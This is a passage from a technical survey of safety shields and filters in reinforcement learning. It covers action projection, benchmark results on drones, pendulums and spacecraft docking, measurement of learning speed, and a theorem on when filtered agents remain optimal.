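For example, suppose a drone has two thrust commands and the shield limits the first to 1. The agent proposes (1.4, 0.5) and the shield executes (1, 0.5). The critic's estimate of the return rises by 3 per unit of the first command and by 1 per unit of the second, so the uncorrected gradient is (3, 1). But raising the first proposal has no effect, because the shield still executes 1, so the corrected gradient is (0, 1). Since the same network parameters usually influence both commands, the error in the first component could also make the second command worse.

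The correction removes the bias but can leave the agent stuck. If the best first command were 0.6, the critic would assign a higher value to an action slightly below 1, but lowering the command from 1.4 to 1.3 would still result in 1. The correct gradient for that command is therefore zero, so the update does not move it back towards the safe range. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025) call the cause action aliasing, meaning that many unsafe proposals lead to the same safe action.

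Training with projection can treat the shield as part of the environment or as part of the policy. In the first case, the critic evaluates the policy's actions before projection, and the algorithm needs no change. In the second, the algorithm calculates gradients through the projection, as Gros and colleagues propose. Markgraf and colleagues prove that both approaches have the same optimal value. For A2C, an on-policy algorithm whose critic evaluates states rather than actions, even the individual updates are identical.

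With deterministic policies, aliasing affects both versions. In the environment version, a perfect critic gives the same value to every proposal that leads to the same safe action, so it provides no gradient back towards the safe set. A real critic is imperfect and may still provide one. In the policy version, the projection itself makes the gradient zero, regardless of the critic's quality.

Markgraf and colleagues tested TD3 and A2C on a pendulum, a quadrotor, an energy-management problem and a navigation task, with seven training runs per configuration. Without further remedies, TD3 did clearly better with the environment version on every task except the pendulum, where it did slightly better with the policy version. Several runs of the policy version failed to converge.

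The usual remedy in the environment version is a penalty proportional to the squared distance between the proposed and executed actions, which gives the agent a reason to move its proposals back into the safe set. The policy version can use a similar term in its training objective, or a second critic that predicts future penalties. With the better of these two remedies, the policy version matched or beat the penalised environment version on all four tasks, but took 3 to 12 times as long to compute. Krasowski and colleagues had left open whether gradient corrections are necessary in practice or a penalty is enough. On this evidence, the environment version with a penalty is a sensible starting point, and the correction is worth trying if there is enough computing time.

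### The benchmark of Krasowski and colleagues

Krasowski and colleagues compared the methods on two simulated tasks. In the first, the agent balances a pendulum using one control input, and the state is the pendulum's angle and its rate of change. In the second, the agent steadies a quadrotor that moves only in a vertical plane, with six state variables, two control inputs and small random disturbances. They trained TD3, SAC, DQN and two versions of PPO, one for continuous actions and one for discrete, with ten random seeds each. Training took 60,000 steps on the pendulum and 200,000 on the quadrotor.

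All methods used the same set of safe states, a continuous counterpart of the winning region. No shielded agent violated the specification. On the quadrotor, random replacement earned more reward during training than projection or masking, on average across the five algorithms. For both replacement and projection, recording the agent's proposed action with a penalty gave the highest reward and the lowest intervention rate.

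The next table gives the mean reward over 30 test episodes for quadrotor agents trained with four of the algorithms. Values closer to zero are better.

| Substitute and record | PPO, continuous | PPO, discrete | TD3 | SAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, proposal | −0.39 | −0.13 | −0.19 | −0.15 |
| Random, proposal with penalty | −0.28 | −0.11 | −0.21 | −0.15 |
| Random, executed action | −0.43 | −0.42 | −0.18 | −0.15 |
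| Random, both | −0.36 | −0.38 | −0.21 | −0.16 |
| Fallback, proposal | −0.27 | −0.34 | −0.26 | −0.21 |
| Fallback, proposal with penalty | −0.31 | −0.19 | −0.20 | −0.17 |
| Projection, proposal | −0.31 | −0.34 | −0.25 | −0.20 |
| Projection, proposal with penalty | −0.33 | −0.24 | −0.22 | −0.19 |
| Projection, executed action | −0.44 | −0.44 | −0.21 | −0.19 |
| Projection, both | −0.39 | −0.35 | −0.21 | −0.20 |
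| No shield | −0.86 | −0.11 | −0.90 | −0.88 |

PPO behaved as the theory predicts. With random replacement and discrete actions, it scored −0.13 with an intervention rate of 2 per cent when it learned from its proposed actions, and −0.42 with a rate of 82 per cent when it learned from executed actions. TD3 and SAC did about as well or slightly better when they learned from executed actions.

The advantage of replacement depends on the substitute action. When the agents recorded plain proposals, random replacement averaged about −0.22 over these four algorithms, while the fixed fallback averaged −0.27, close to projection's average of about −0.28. Projection also required more corrections. With SAC, the shield intervened on 52 per cent of steps under projection and 5 per cent under random replacement. The penalty hardly changed either rate for SAC, but with discrete PPO it reduced the intervention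 rate under projection from 46 to 2 per cent.

DQN scored between −0.05 and −0.09 with every form of replacement and projection, but −0.15 with masking. TD3 scored best with masking, at −0.16, but PPO scored poorly with it, at −0.43 with continuous actions and −0.25 with discrete ones. For continuous actions, part of the loss may come from requiring the safe range to have the same centre as the full range.

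On the pendulum task, nearly all combinations scored between −0.06 and −0.15. The clear exceptions were the two versions of PPO with projection and executed actions, which scored −1.14 with continuous actions and −0.52 with discrete actions.

These results are strong evidence against training PPO on substituted actions, because the damage was large and appeared on both tasks. The ranking of the other methods is less certain, because the standard deviations for PPO on the quadrotor reached 0.16, larger than many of the differences between methods. Krasowski and colleagues also mention an energy-management study by Ceusters and colleagues (2023) in which a fixed fallback did better than random replacement.

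Both tasks also reward the agent for staying near a resting point well inside the safe set, so a penalty for unsafe proposals pushes it towards its goal. The penalty slightly reduced A2C's reward in the navigation task of Markgraf and colleagues, where the best safe route runs close to obstacles. Penalised agents also settled on a worse path in the 2017 grid world. Krasowski and colleagues expect their results to apply to real systems that engineers can describe with simple models plus disturbances, but they call for tests on more complex tasks.

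### Choosing a connection

An engineer has to choose both how to prevent unsafe actions and what to record for the agent to learn from. A bad choice often shows up first in the intervention rate, because the reward alone does not show how much the agent relies on the shield.

| Choice | What speaks for it | Symptom of a bad choice |
|---|---|---|
| Masking | Few discrete actions; no corrections to learn from | With continuous actions, the mask leaves out much of the safe range |
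| Random safe action | Safe actions are easy to sample; best average in the benchmark | Behaviour stays erratic because corrections remain frequent |
| Fixed fallback | Only one safe action is known, or time is short | The agent spends most of its time braking or hovering |
| Ranked list | The agent can rank discrete actions | Every action on the list is often unsafe |
| Projection | Continuous actions and an existing formula for the safe set | Actions stay at the edge of the safe set, or the solver finds no solution |
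| Record the proposal | On-policy algorithms such as PPO and A2C | The agent keeps making unsafe proposals |
| Record the proposal with a penalty | The goal lies well inside the safe set | The agent avoids good routes that pass close to danger |
| Record the executed action, or both | Off-policy algorithms such as TD3 and SAC | Under PPO, reward stays low and the intervention rate high |
| Calculate gradients through the projection | Deterministic policies and ample computing time | Some training runs never converge |

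## Measuring the effect on learning speed

Learning speed is the rate at which an agent's learning shortfall shrinks during training. Researchers often measure it by counting the environment steps (the moves the agent makes while training) until the agent's return passes a chosen threshold and stays above it. The choice of threshold can determine which agent appears to learn faster. In the invented drone example, the best policy the shield allows has a return of 0.67, and the best policy overall has a return of 0.78. Either the shielded or the unshielded agent may reach a threshold of 0.6 first, but the shielded agent can never reach 0.7, however fast it learns.

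Measuring each agent instead against the best return it can achieve would make a shield that left only one poor route look excellent, because the agent would learn that route almost at once. Plotting the full learning curves, and marking the best possible return with and without the shield where it is known, avoids both problems.

### Baselines and records

A comparison with a single unshielded agent shows that shielding made a difference but not why. Three unshielded baselines separate the possible reasons.

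| Agent | What it receives | What it helps to show |
|---|---|---|
| Unshielded, no penalty | Task reward only | The total effect of adding safety information |
| Unshielded, with penalty | Task reward minus a penalty for each violation | Whether ordinary reward design achieves the same gain |
| Unshielded, same knowledge | The shield's list of safe actions, which it may ignore | How much of the gain comes from information |
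| Shielded | The same list, enforced | How much the blocking itself adds |

The same-knowledge agent can receive the list as an extra input, or a penalty whenever it picks an action the shield would have blocked. It then learns about dangers before it meets them, as the shielded agent does. This baseline matters because extra knowledge can speed up learning by itself. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2022), agents that could observe only part of the state learned faster even without a shield when they received a state estimator, a component that tracks which states they might be in.

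The penalty also needs tuning, because a badly chosen one makes the baseline needlessly weak. Huang and Ontañón (2020), in *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms*, trained PPO agents to harvest resources in a simple strategy game, with four random seeds per setting. Most actions broke the rules of the game, so the experiment concerns invalid actions rather than dangerous ones. On a map of 4 × 4 cells, masked agents solved the task after 9 per cent of the training steps and agents with a penalty of 0.01 per invalid action after 14 per cent, while agents with a penalty of 1 ended with a return of zero. On the three larger maps, no penalty setting averaged a return above 1, while masking reached 40 every time.

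The next table lists what to record for every agent.

| Record | Reason |
|---|---|
| Return without violation penalties, in separate test episodes | Penalties mix task performance with crashes |
| Violations during training | An agent may learn fast by taking risks |
| Intervention rate | A high rate means the agent still relies on the shield |
| Environment steps | Episodes differ in length, so counting them can mislead |
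| Wall-clock time | Every shield query takes time |
| Synthesis time and hours spent on the model | The ordinary baselines need neither |

With masking, the agent never proposes a blocked action, so the intervention rate is always zero. A useful substitute is the total probability that the policy would give to blocked actions if the mask were off.

The time records add up as follows, where N is the number of steps and C the number of crashes:

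total time = modelling + synthesis + N(t_step + t_query) + C · t_reset

Which part of training takes the most time depends on the setting. The slower shield in the drone-delivery tests of Heck and colleagues handles 700 queries a second, so it adds less than three minutes over 120,000 training steps. A reset takes almost no time in a simulator, but if someone has to spend a minute retrieving a real drone after each crash, 300 crashes add five hours.

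Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) come close to this protocol in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*. They compare their shielded agents with a penalised unshielded agent and with an "oracle" agent, whose shield uses the true transition probabilities. They leave the penalties out of the reward plots, count unsafe episodes separately and repeat each run 100 times. The separate count was necessary because, in two of the five environments, the more frequent positive rewards outweighed a strong penalty and the unshielded agent remained far less safe.

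### Why shields often speed up learning

Suppose a drone has to pass through 20 cells in a row. In each cell, three of its four actions move it to the next cell, and the fourth crashes it and ends the episode. The drone earns a reward of 1 at the end of the row and nothing before. An untrained agent acts at random, so it reaches the end with probability 0.75²⁰, or about once in 315 episodes. A shield removes the fatal action from every cell, so a shielded agent always reaches the end and has a reward to learn from after its first episode.

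Counting episodes exaggerates the difference, because crashes cut the unshielded agent's episodes short. Its average episode lasts 1 + 0.75 + 0.75² + … + 0.75¹⁹ steps, or about 4. The unshielded agent therefore takes about 1,260 steps on average to reach its first success, compared with 20 for the shielded agent. The shielded agent's advantage is a factor of 63 when measured in steps, rather than 315 when measured in episodes.

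The shield's advantage shrinks again if crashes carry a penalty. Without a penalty, a crash earns zero, like everything else the agent has experienced, so the agent learns nothing until its first success. With a penalty, an agent that keeps a separate estimate for each action in each cell lowers its estimate of a fatal action after a single crash. If it always picks an action with the highest estimate, it crashes at most once per cell and reaches the end by its 21st episode. An agent that starts with low estimates for the 20 fatal actions succeeds in its first episode, like the shielded agent.

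In this example, knowledge alone is enough for the first success, but blocking becomes useful once the agent explores. If the well-informed agent picks a random action on 5 per cent of its steps, it has a 1.25 per cent chance of crashing in each cell and fails in about 22 per cent of episodes. The shielded agent can still reach the end however often it explores.

Penalties work less well with neural networks, which do not keep a separate estimate for each situation. Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms*, examine actions that are rarely valid but essential, such as descending a staircase. They count an action as valid if it is both possible and safe. Each time an unmasked agent tries to descend where there are no stairs, training makes the action less likely. Because the network uses the same parameters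 for all states, the action also becomes less likely at staircases the agent has not reached yet. For a simplified network with fixed features, Zabounidis and colleagues prove that

π(a|s*) ≤ e^(−K)/n

Here s* is a state the agent has not visited, a is an action that is valid there, n is the number of actions, and K is the suppression built up over training. The bound holds as long as the features of s* resemble those of the visited states and a is worse than some valid alternative in every visited state.

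In Craftax, a game with 43 actions, the probability that an agent trained without masking would descend at a staircase started at about 0.023 and fell below 0.0001 within 50 million frames. It stayed below 0.01 for more than 100 million frames, so the agent could not reach the deeper floors. With masking, the probability stayed between about 0.5 and 1. In a simpler task with doors to open, the largest of the three network designs reached a return of 1.0 after 63 per cent of training with masking and 84 per cent without. That comparison used only four seeds, with standard deviations of 12 and 11 percentage points, but a smaller recurrent network showed a clearer gap, at 16 per cent with masking and 29 per cent without. A shield that masks unsafe actions should have the same advantage over penalties, since it also keeps blocked actions out of the update.

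Shielding helps learning in two other ways. Könighofer and colleagues point out that the reward function can be simpler when the shield enforces some of the objectives. *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025) notes that shielded episodes last longer, which improves learning when rewards are rare.

### When shields slow learning down

A shield slows learning when it closes the route that is easiest to discover. Suppose a drone can reach a target in three correct moves through a narrow gap or in six by a detour. It chooses among four actions at each step, and a wrong move sends it back to the start. If it chooses at random, it reaches the target through the gap in about one attempt in 4³ = 64. If the shield blocks the last move through the gap, the drone must take the detour, which it completes in about one attempt in 4⁶ = 4,096. Once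 the drone has learned the detour, it takes only three more steps than the gap, but the first success takes 64 times as many attempts on average.

*Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall, 2025) compares PPO with and without a shield in six environments, from a grid of 81 states to a Pacman game with more than 100,000. Shielded PPO converged slightly more slowly in four of them and much more slowly in the other two. In those two, the agent had to cross a 20 × 20 grid containing lava, and each move had a 4 per cent chance of going in a random other direction. The unshielded agent converged immediately on the path straight up, whose risk exceeded the 1 per cent limit. The shielded agent had to find a bridge in one version and a way round the lava in the other.

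The unshielded agent was therefore solving an easier problem than the shielded one. CPO and a Lagrangian version of PPO, which like shielded PPO had to respect a safety constraint, did significantly worse than shielded PPO in every environment. The shield's design may also explain some of the delay, because it lets the agent decide how to use its permitted risk and so gives it more states and actions to learn about.

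Blocking exploration can also stop an agent from improving on the first route it finds. In the algorithm of Brorholt and colleagues, the agent normally takes only actions the shield allows, but its random exploratory actions may be ones the shield forbids. When the researchers restricted exploration to allowed actions as well, the agent eventually stopped exploring once the shield had found one acceptable route. The shield's model was estimated from the agent's own experience, so the restriction also prevented the agent from collecting the data needed to show that other routes were safe. The restriction made little difference in some environments, but in two of the five it kept the agent from discovering better routes. Allowing forbidden actions during exploration brings back some of the risk the shield was meant to prevent.

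A stricter shield can slow learning even when the model is correct. In Könighofer and colleagues' windy-city demonstration, agents whose shields tolerated a collision risk of 3 or 5 per cent learned faster than both the unshielded agent and the one with a zero-risk shield.

Replacing the agent's actions can slow learning even if the shield allows every good policy. For example, PPO performed poorly with replaced actions in the benchmark by Krasowski and colleagues.

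### The experiments of 2017

Alshiekh and colleagues tested shields in four domains: two grid worlds, a simulated car, the Atari game Seaquest and the hot-water tank. In both grid worlds, a robot had to visit coloured regions in a fixed order without hitting anything. It learned by Q-learning, with a separate estimate for each state and action. The smaller world had 9 × 9 cells and four bombs, and the robot could stand on a bomb for at most two consecutive steps. The larger world had 15 × 9 cells and an opponent that circled the centre.

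The experiment in the smaller world compared a plain unshielded agent, an unshielded agent with large penalties for unsafe actions, and a shielded agent that ranked three actions and received penalties for corrections. The shielded agent learned fastest. The plain agent eventually reached the same maximum reward, but the heavily penalised one did not. In the larger world, shielded agents also tended to learn faster, but only the agent with a three-action ranking and no penalties found the optimal path.

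The car had to drive clockwise round a block in an area of 480 × 480 pixels. It moved 3 pixels per step and could turn by at most 7.5 degrees, and a deep Q-network chose among eight headings. The only input the shield needed was which walls were less than 60 pixels away. The researchers computed the shield in 2 seconds. The shielded car learned faster than the unshielded one and never crashed.

In Seaquest, the agent controls a submarine that picks up divers and avoids or destroys other objects. The specification required the submarine to surface before its oxygen ran out and forbade it to surface without any divers while it still had enough oxygen. The shield prevented all violations but did not change the agent's performance, probably because the two rules concern only a small part of the game. The agent still had to learn to find divers and fight from images of the screen, without help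 from the shield.

In the water tank experiment, agents learned with Q-learning or the closely related SARSA. The heater's energy use had several local minima, so an agent could settle on a water level that was better than its neighbours but not the best. Shielded and unshielded agents all reached an optimal policy, but the shielded ones took significantly less time.

These experiments showed that a shield need not slow learning and sometimes speeds it up considerably. They do not give a reliable estimate of the size of the effect, because Alshiekh and colleagues do not say how many runs each learning curve represents.

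### Newer experiments with drones, lava and adversaries

In their 2025 review, Könighofer and colleagues return to the problem of a moving opponent, this time with a neural network. One drone has to deliver a package in a grid it shares with a second drone, which the shield assumes is trying to collide with it. They trained agents using a version of PPO that accepts masks, with its default settings, and averaged the results over five runs of about 120,000 steps. The shielded agent converged much sooner and had no collisions, though the unshielded agent eventually caught up in reward.

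In June 2026, Pranger and Könighofer published MiniGridSafe, a collection of small grid worlds for testing shields. They used it in two experiments that compared PPO with masks to ordinary PPO, again averaging over five runs.

In the first experiment, the agent has to cross slippery tiles near lava, with a 0.1 probability of slipping in the direction a tile slopes. It earns 1 for reaching the goal and loses 1 for falling into the lava. One shield blocked an action if the risk of ever reaching the lava afterwards exceeded 1 per cent, even with the safest possible behaviour, and the other used a threshold of 0.1 per cent. With either shield, the agent reached a high reward early in training and had few accidents. The unshielded agent also reached a reasonable reward, but it kept falling into the lava throughout training.

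In the second experiment, an adversary patrolled a fixed route. The agent earned 1 for reaching the goal, lost 1 if the adversary caught it, and lost 0.01 per step. The shield allowed no risk, even if the adversary moved in the worst possible way. The shielded agent soon learned to reach the goal. The unshielded agent never learned to avoid the adversary, and its reward stayed low throughout training.

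The unshielded agent caught up in the review's task but failed in a similar one. With a fixed training budget, it is unclear whether an agent that fails would eventually have learned. The size of the gap is also uncertain, because the rewards in all three experiments include penalties for violations. A plot of successful deliveries or goals reached would show progress on the task alone.

### How far the claim holds

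Across these results, shields tended to help most when avoiding hazards was most of the task. This was true of the tasks with the hostile drone and the patrolling adversary, but not of Seaquest. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) offers a cleaner comparison because it uses the same simulated car, learning algorithm and type of safety filter on two tasks. In Circle, the car earns more reward by driving fast along a circle inside a square wall, which also makes it more likely to hit the wall. In Goal, the car drives to a fixed point among four pillars, and the shortest path often avoids them.

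The researchers trained SAC agents with five seeds, giving every method 150,000 steps on Circle and 100,000 on Goal. Their rollout-based filter simulates each proposed action followed by an attempt to stop safely, and overrides the action if the simulated stop fails. It prevented all violations on both tasks. Agents with this filter converged substantially faster than the others on Circle, but the gain was smaller on Goal. The researchers suggest that this is because there was less unsafe exploration to remove on Goal.

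Task size is a weaker objection than it was in 2017. The grid worlds of that year had at most 135 cells, and the newer drone and MiniGridSafe demonstrations still use small grids. However, the simulated car has more than 40 continuous observations, and masking also helped in Craftax. Neither result shows that a shield computed from a formal specification speeds up learning at that scale, because the car's filter relied on a learned fallback policy and a simulator, and the Craftax masks came directly from the game's rules.

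The agents' unequal knowledge is harder to dismiss. In the drone and MiniGridSafe experiments, the shield had a model of the environment's movements, which the unshielded agent had to learn. In Seaquest, the shield read depth, oxygen and the number of divers from the simulator, while the agent saw only the screen. In the 2017 grid worlds, the shield also gave the agent more updates per step. When the shield rejected an action, the agent updated at least two estimates, and up to four if it had ranked three actions. The car's filter also relied on a fallback policy from earlier training, which the step counts for Circle and Goal leave out.

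These experiments support the claim that an engineer who already has a good model can often save training steps by turning it into a shield. But none of them gave an unshielded agent the same knowledge as the shield, so they do not show that blocking actions speeds up learning more than other uses of the model would, such as training the agent in it first.

Results from offline RL, where an agent learns from a fixed dataset, fit the view that the knowledge built into a shield partly replaces experience. In *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026), shielded methods needed less data to reach a given performance, and their advantage was greatest when data were scarce. With enough data, shielded and unshielded methods tended to perform similarly.

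## Measuring the effect on final reward, with the shield on and off

An agent that learns quickly may still end up with a poor policy. Alshiekh and colleagues argued in 2017 that a convergent algorithm still converges with a fixed shield, because the shield and its environment form another MDP. But it converges to the best policy in the shielded MDP, which may be worse than the best safe policy in the original one. For example, if a shield allowed a delivery drone only to hover, every convergent algorithm would learn a policy that makes no deliveries.

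The argument also applies only while the shield stays on. Engineers who want to remove it after training need to measure the return again without it, because an agent can earn a high return while shielded without having learned to avoid danger on its own.

### A theorem about perfect filters

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) gives conditions under which the best filtered policy is as good as the best safe one. The agent must maximise its expected return with zero probability of ever entering a failure state. The paper studies safety filters, which can act directly on continuous states.

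Their definitions start from sets of states in which the agent can remain forever. A set is controlled-invariant if, from every state in it, the agent has some way of acting that keeps it inside, whatever random outcomes occur. Ω* is the largest such set without a failure state, and corresponds to the winning region of a safety game. An action is safe if it cannot lead out of Ω*:

A_safe(s) = {a : every possible outcome of a in s lies in Ω*}

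A filter φ takes a state and a proposed action and returns the action to execute. It is perfect if two conditions hold in every state of Ω*:

1. φ(s, a) is in A_safe(s) for every proposal a.
2. φ(s, a) = a whenever a is in A_safe(s).

The first condition rules out failures, and the second rules out excess blocking. If braking is always safe, a filter that always brakes meets only the first condition.

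The filtered MDP treats the filter as part of the environment. Proposing a has the outcome and the reward of executing φ(s, a):

P_φ(s′|s, a) = P(s′|s, φ(s, a)) and r_φ(s, a) = r(s, φ(s, a))

The theorem assumes that a perfect filter exists, that every training episode starts in Ω*, that rewards are bounded, and that the transition probabilities, the rewards and the filter do not change over time. It also needs some technical conditions on continuous spaces. It then makes three claims:

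- **Safety.** The agent never leaves Ω*, whatever it proposes during training.
- **Convergence.** An algorithm that converges on discounted MDPs with bounded rewards also converges on the filtered MDP.
- **Optimality.** If a policy comes within ε of the best return in the filtered MDP, then the same policy, run through the filter, comes within ε of the best safe policy in the original MDP.

The safety claim follows from the first condition by the same induction as for a shield. The convergence claim is the 2017 argument again. For optimality, the proof compares the equations that define the best value V(s) in the two problems:

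Filtered: V(s) = max over all a of { r(s, φ(s, a)) + γE[V(s′)] }, where s′ follows φ(s, a)

Safe: V(s) = max over a in A_safe(s) of { r(s, a) + γE[V(s′)] }, where s′ follows a

Both maxima cover the same executed actions, because the first condition ensures that every proposal results in a safe action and the second ensures that the agent can execute any safe action by proposing it. In the earlier example, the drone's safe speeds of 0, 1 and 2 m/s are worth 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, and projection changes 3 and 4 m/s to 2 m/s, so the maximum is 0.8 with or without the two unsafe proposals. Because γ is below 1, each equation has exactly one bounded solution, so the best values are equal in every state. A policy's return in the filtered MDP also equals the return of its executed actions in the original MDP, which completes the proof.

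Of the three losses, a perfect filter eliminates the loss from excess blocking, and a convergent algorithm reduces the learning shortfall towards zero. For finite MDPs, the first part already follows from the classical result that Heck and colleagues restate. The theorem extends it to continuous states and to agents whose actions the filter replaces.

### Where the theorem stops

The theorem compares the filtered agent with the best safe policy, so it does not show whether the safety rule itself reduces the return. In the invented example with the second drone, a perfect filter would raise the attainable return from 0.67 to 0.74, but the narrow gap would still yield 0.78. Oh and colleagues conclude that the trade-off between safety and performance is not inherent. That is true of the filter, but the rule it enforces can still lower the attainable return.

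The result also assumes unlimited training, and Oh and colleagues leave the speed of convergence to future work. The convergence guarantee carries over only if the algorithm's other requirements still hold with the filter on, such as suitable step sizes and enough visits to every state and action.

The filter must allow every safe action that matters for the return. If it also changed 2 m/s to 1 m/s, the best proposal would be worth 0.5, and training could not recover the difference.

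Removing the filter after training invalidates the guarantee, because the theorem covers the policy and the filter together. In the example above, a policy that always proposes 4 m/s is optimal with the filter, which slows the drone to 2 m/s, but without the filter the drone flies into the building.

### The tests in Safety Gymnasium

Oh and colleagues tested the theory on the Circle and Goal tasks from the Safety Gymnasium benchmark. They could not compute a perfect filter for the simulated car, because the exact method works for up to about six continuous state variables and the car has 40 observations in Circle and 72 in Goal. Instead, they used RL to train a fallback policy to avoid failure and a value function to estimate whether that policy will succeed.

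They built two filters from these parts. The rollout-based filter checks for a safe stop by simulating up to 100 steps of the fallback policy. The value-based filter instead compares the learned value with a threshold. The researchers tried several thresholds and kept the one with the highest return and fewest violations.

The rollout-based filter blocks a safe action if its fallback policy couldn't stop the car afterwards but a better one could. The value-based filter can both block safe actions and allow unsafe ones, and it let some violations through.

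The baselines were plain SAC, whose episodes ended at the first violation, and constrained policy optimisation (CPO), a method for constrained MDPs. On Goal, both filtered agents matched or exceeded plain SAC in final return. CPO scored much lower within the training budget and caught up only after much longer training. On Circle, the agent with the rollout-based filter finished well above all the others. The agent with the value-based filter and plain SAC finished with similar returns, and CPO again needed extra training to reach that level. The value-based filter allowed fewer violations than either baseline on both tasks.

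The theorem cannot explain why a filtered agent beat plain SAC on Circle, so plain SAC must have learned a worse policy than it could have. The comparison measures only the net effect of the filters, so they may also have blocked useful actions.

Two details favoured the filtered agents. CPO's neural networks had 64 neurons per layer instead of 256. The fallback policy took 2 million training steps, 13 to 20 times as many as each task policy, although the same filter can serve any number of tasks with the same dynamics and failure states.

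### Four combinations of training and deployment

Keeping the shield after training preserves its guarantee, but engineers can have good reasons to remove it. *CBF-RL* (Yang, Werner and colleagues, 2025) notes that noisy estimates of a robot's state make a filter hard to use on real hardware. Computation can also be an obstacle. In *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* (Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin, 2026), a joint filter covering 20 robots took 16.9 milliseconds per step, a third of the time available. A shield may also be more cautious than the task requires.

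To separate the effects of the shield in training from its effects in deployment, an engineer has to test four combinations.

| Shield in training | Shield in deployment | What the result measures |
|---|---|---|
| Off | Off | Ordinary RL |
| Off | On | A shield added to a finished agent |
| On | On | The shielded system that the theorem describes |
| On | Off | What the agent can do without the shield it trained with |

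If the shield will stay on after training, the second and third rows show whether training with it was worthwhile. If it will be removed, the first and fourth rows show this instead. A drop from the third row to the fourth shows that the agent relies on the shield, but not that shielded training caused the reliance, because an agent trained without a shield might do just as badly alone.

Comparing only the first and third rows mixes the two effects. In *Learning When to Act*, Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues (2026) disabled a safeguard on three simulated machines and found that the controllers had to act 1.27 to 1.84 times as often. The agents apparently also trained without the safeguard, so the experiment does not test the effect of removing it after training.

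Recent work favours training with the filter on if it will stay on in deployment. *FAITH* (2026), a study of learned filters for systems with many state variables, reports a lower return when the agent does not train through the filter, because the policy then does not adapt to it. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026), which trains robots for a competitive game, uses the same filter in training and deployment so that the policies learn tactics that avoid unnecessary corrections.

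### The docking experiments of 2022

*Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* (Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues, 2022) tested all four combinations of training and testing agents with and without run time assurance, a name for safeguards that monitor a controller and override its unsafe actions. The researchers trained 880 agents with PPO or SAC, ten for each of 88 settings, then ran each trained agent in 100 test episodes with and without the safeguard.

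One task was to balance a pendulum. In the others, a spacecraft had to dock with another in two or three dimensions. It started 100 to 150 metres away and had to come within 20 metres at no more than 0.2 metres per second, while keeping to a speed limit that fell as it got closer.

Some safeguards switched to a backup controller at the last moment, and others made the smallest correction that kept the spacecraft safe. Each safeguard detected danger either by using a formula for the safe set or by simulating the backup controller.

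The next table shows how often PPO agents docked in two dimensions when tested with the safeguard on and with it off.

| Training | Backup controller, formula | Backup controller, simulation | Smallest correction, formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard, no penalty | 60% → 47% | 73% → 27% | 61% → 37% |
| No safeguard, penalty for violations | 67% → 68% | 91% → 93% | 68% → 69% |
| Safeguard, no penalty | 85% → 83% | 92% → 34% | 96% → 23% |
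| Safeguard, penalty for interventions | 88% → 89% | 73% → 46% | 93% → 80% |

Hamilton and colleagues conclude that agents sometimes come to depend on the safeguard, but only if they train with it. Their data do not support the second claim. In the middle column, unpenalised agents that trained with the safeguard fell from 92 to 34 per cent when it was switched off, but those that trained without it also fell, from 73 to 27 per cent. Most of the drop therefore cannot result from training with the safeguard.

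The two groups behaved alike because the reward included no penalty for breaking the speed limit, so nothing in training discouraged it, whether or not a safeguard corrected the agent. Agents that trained without a safeguard but were penalized for speeding docked equally often in both tests.

Penalties for interventions worked less reliably, perhaps because they were small. Each intervention reduced the reward by 0.001, while each step above the speed limit reduced it by at least 0.1. In the middle column, penalised agents still triggered about 108 interventions per flight, for a total penalty of about 0.11, compared with a reward of 1 for docking. Hamilton and colleagues left the effect of the penalty's size to future work.

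Docking rates can also be high despite many violations. In the first column, agents trained with the safeguard and no penalty docked on 83 per cent of flights with the safeguard off, but they broke the speed limit on about 155 steps per flight. Agents trained with both broke it on about one step per flight.

Random variation between training runs limits what the table can show. The agents in the first row trained without a safeguard, so their results when tested without one should differ between columns only by chance. Those results range from 27 to 47 per cent, so the gap between 23 and 37 per cent in the last column is weak evidence that the safeguard did harm. When tested with the safeguard on, however, unpenalised agents that had trained with it did better than those that had trained without it in all three columns, by 19 to 35 percentage points. This is consistent with the argument for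 training with any filter that will stay on after training.

The pendulum shows dependence on the safeguard more clearly. PPO agents trained without a safeguard scored about 988 out of 1,000 with it on or off. Agents trained on the safeguard's corrected actions scored 851 with it on and 307 with it off. With it off, they kept the pendulum within its limits for an average of only 65 of 200 steps. The benchmark by Krasowski and colleagues showed that recording corrected actions was already a poor choice for PPO.

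The SAC agents rarely docked under any conditions, so their docking rates give little evidence of whether they depended on the shield. Hamilton and colleagues attribute the low rates partly to reward values that other researchers had chosen for PPO.

### Switching the shield off gradually

Carr, Jansen and colleagues, in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, instead let the agent keep learning after they removed the shield. They used six grid tasks, such as reaching a goal among moving robots or collecting rocks. The agent could observe only part of the state and rarely received rewards. The shield masked every action that could lead to a forbidden state or a dead end. Most of the experiments used REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient algorithm.

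With the shield on, agents learned faster and often finished with more reward. On one task, agents without the researchers' extra knowledge settled in a corner where the moving robots could not reach them. They averaged a reward of −100, while the best policy earned 991. On another task, Evade, the shield made little difference because the actions it blocked seldom caused a collision. When the researchers made the whole state visible, even unshielded agents quickly found the best policy on every task. The shield therefore raised final reward mainly by helping the agent find rare rewards with incomplete information.

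To test removing the shield, Carr and colleagues kept it on for the first 1,000 of 5,000 training episodes, then either switched it off at once or applied it with a probability that fell gradually from 1 to 0. The next table shows the number of violations over the 5,000 episodes, averaged across the six tasks, with at most one violation per episode.

| Shield | Violations during learning | Violations after learning |
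|---|---|---|
| Never on | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Always on | 0 | 0 |
| Switched off at once | 1,867 | 502 |
| Switched off gradually | 27 | 5 |

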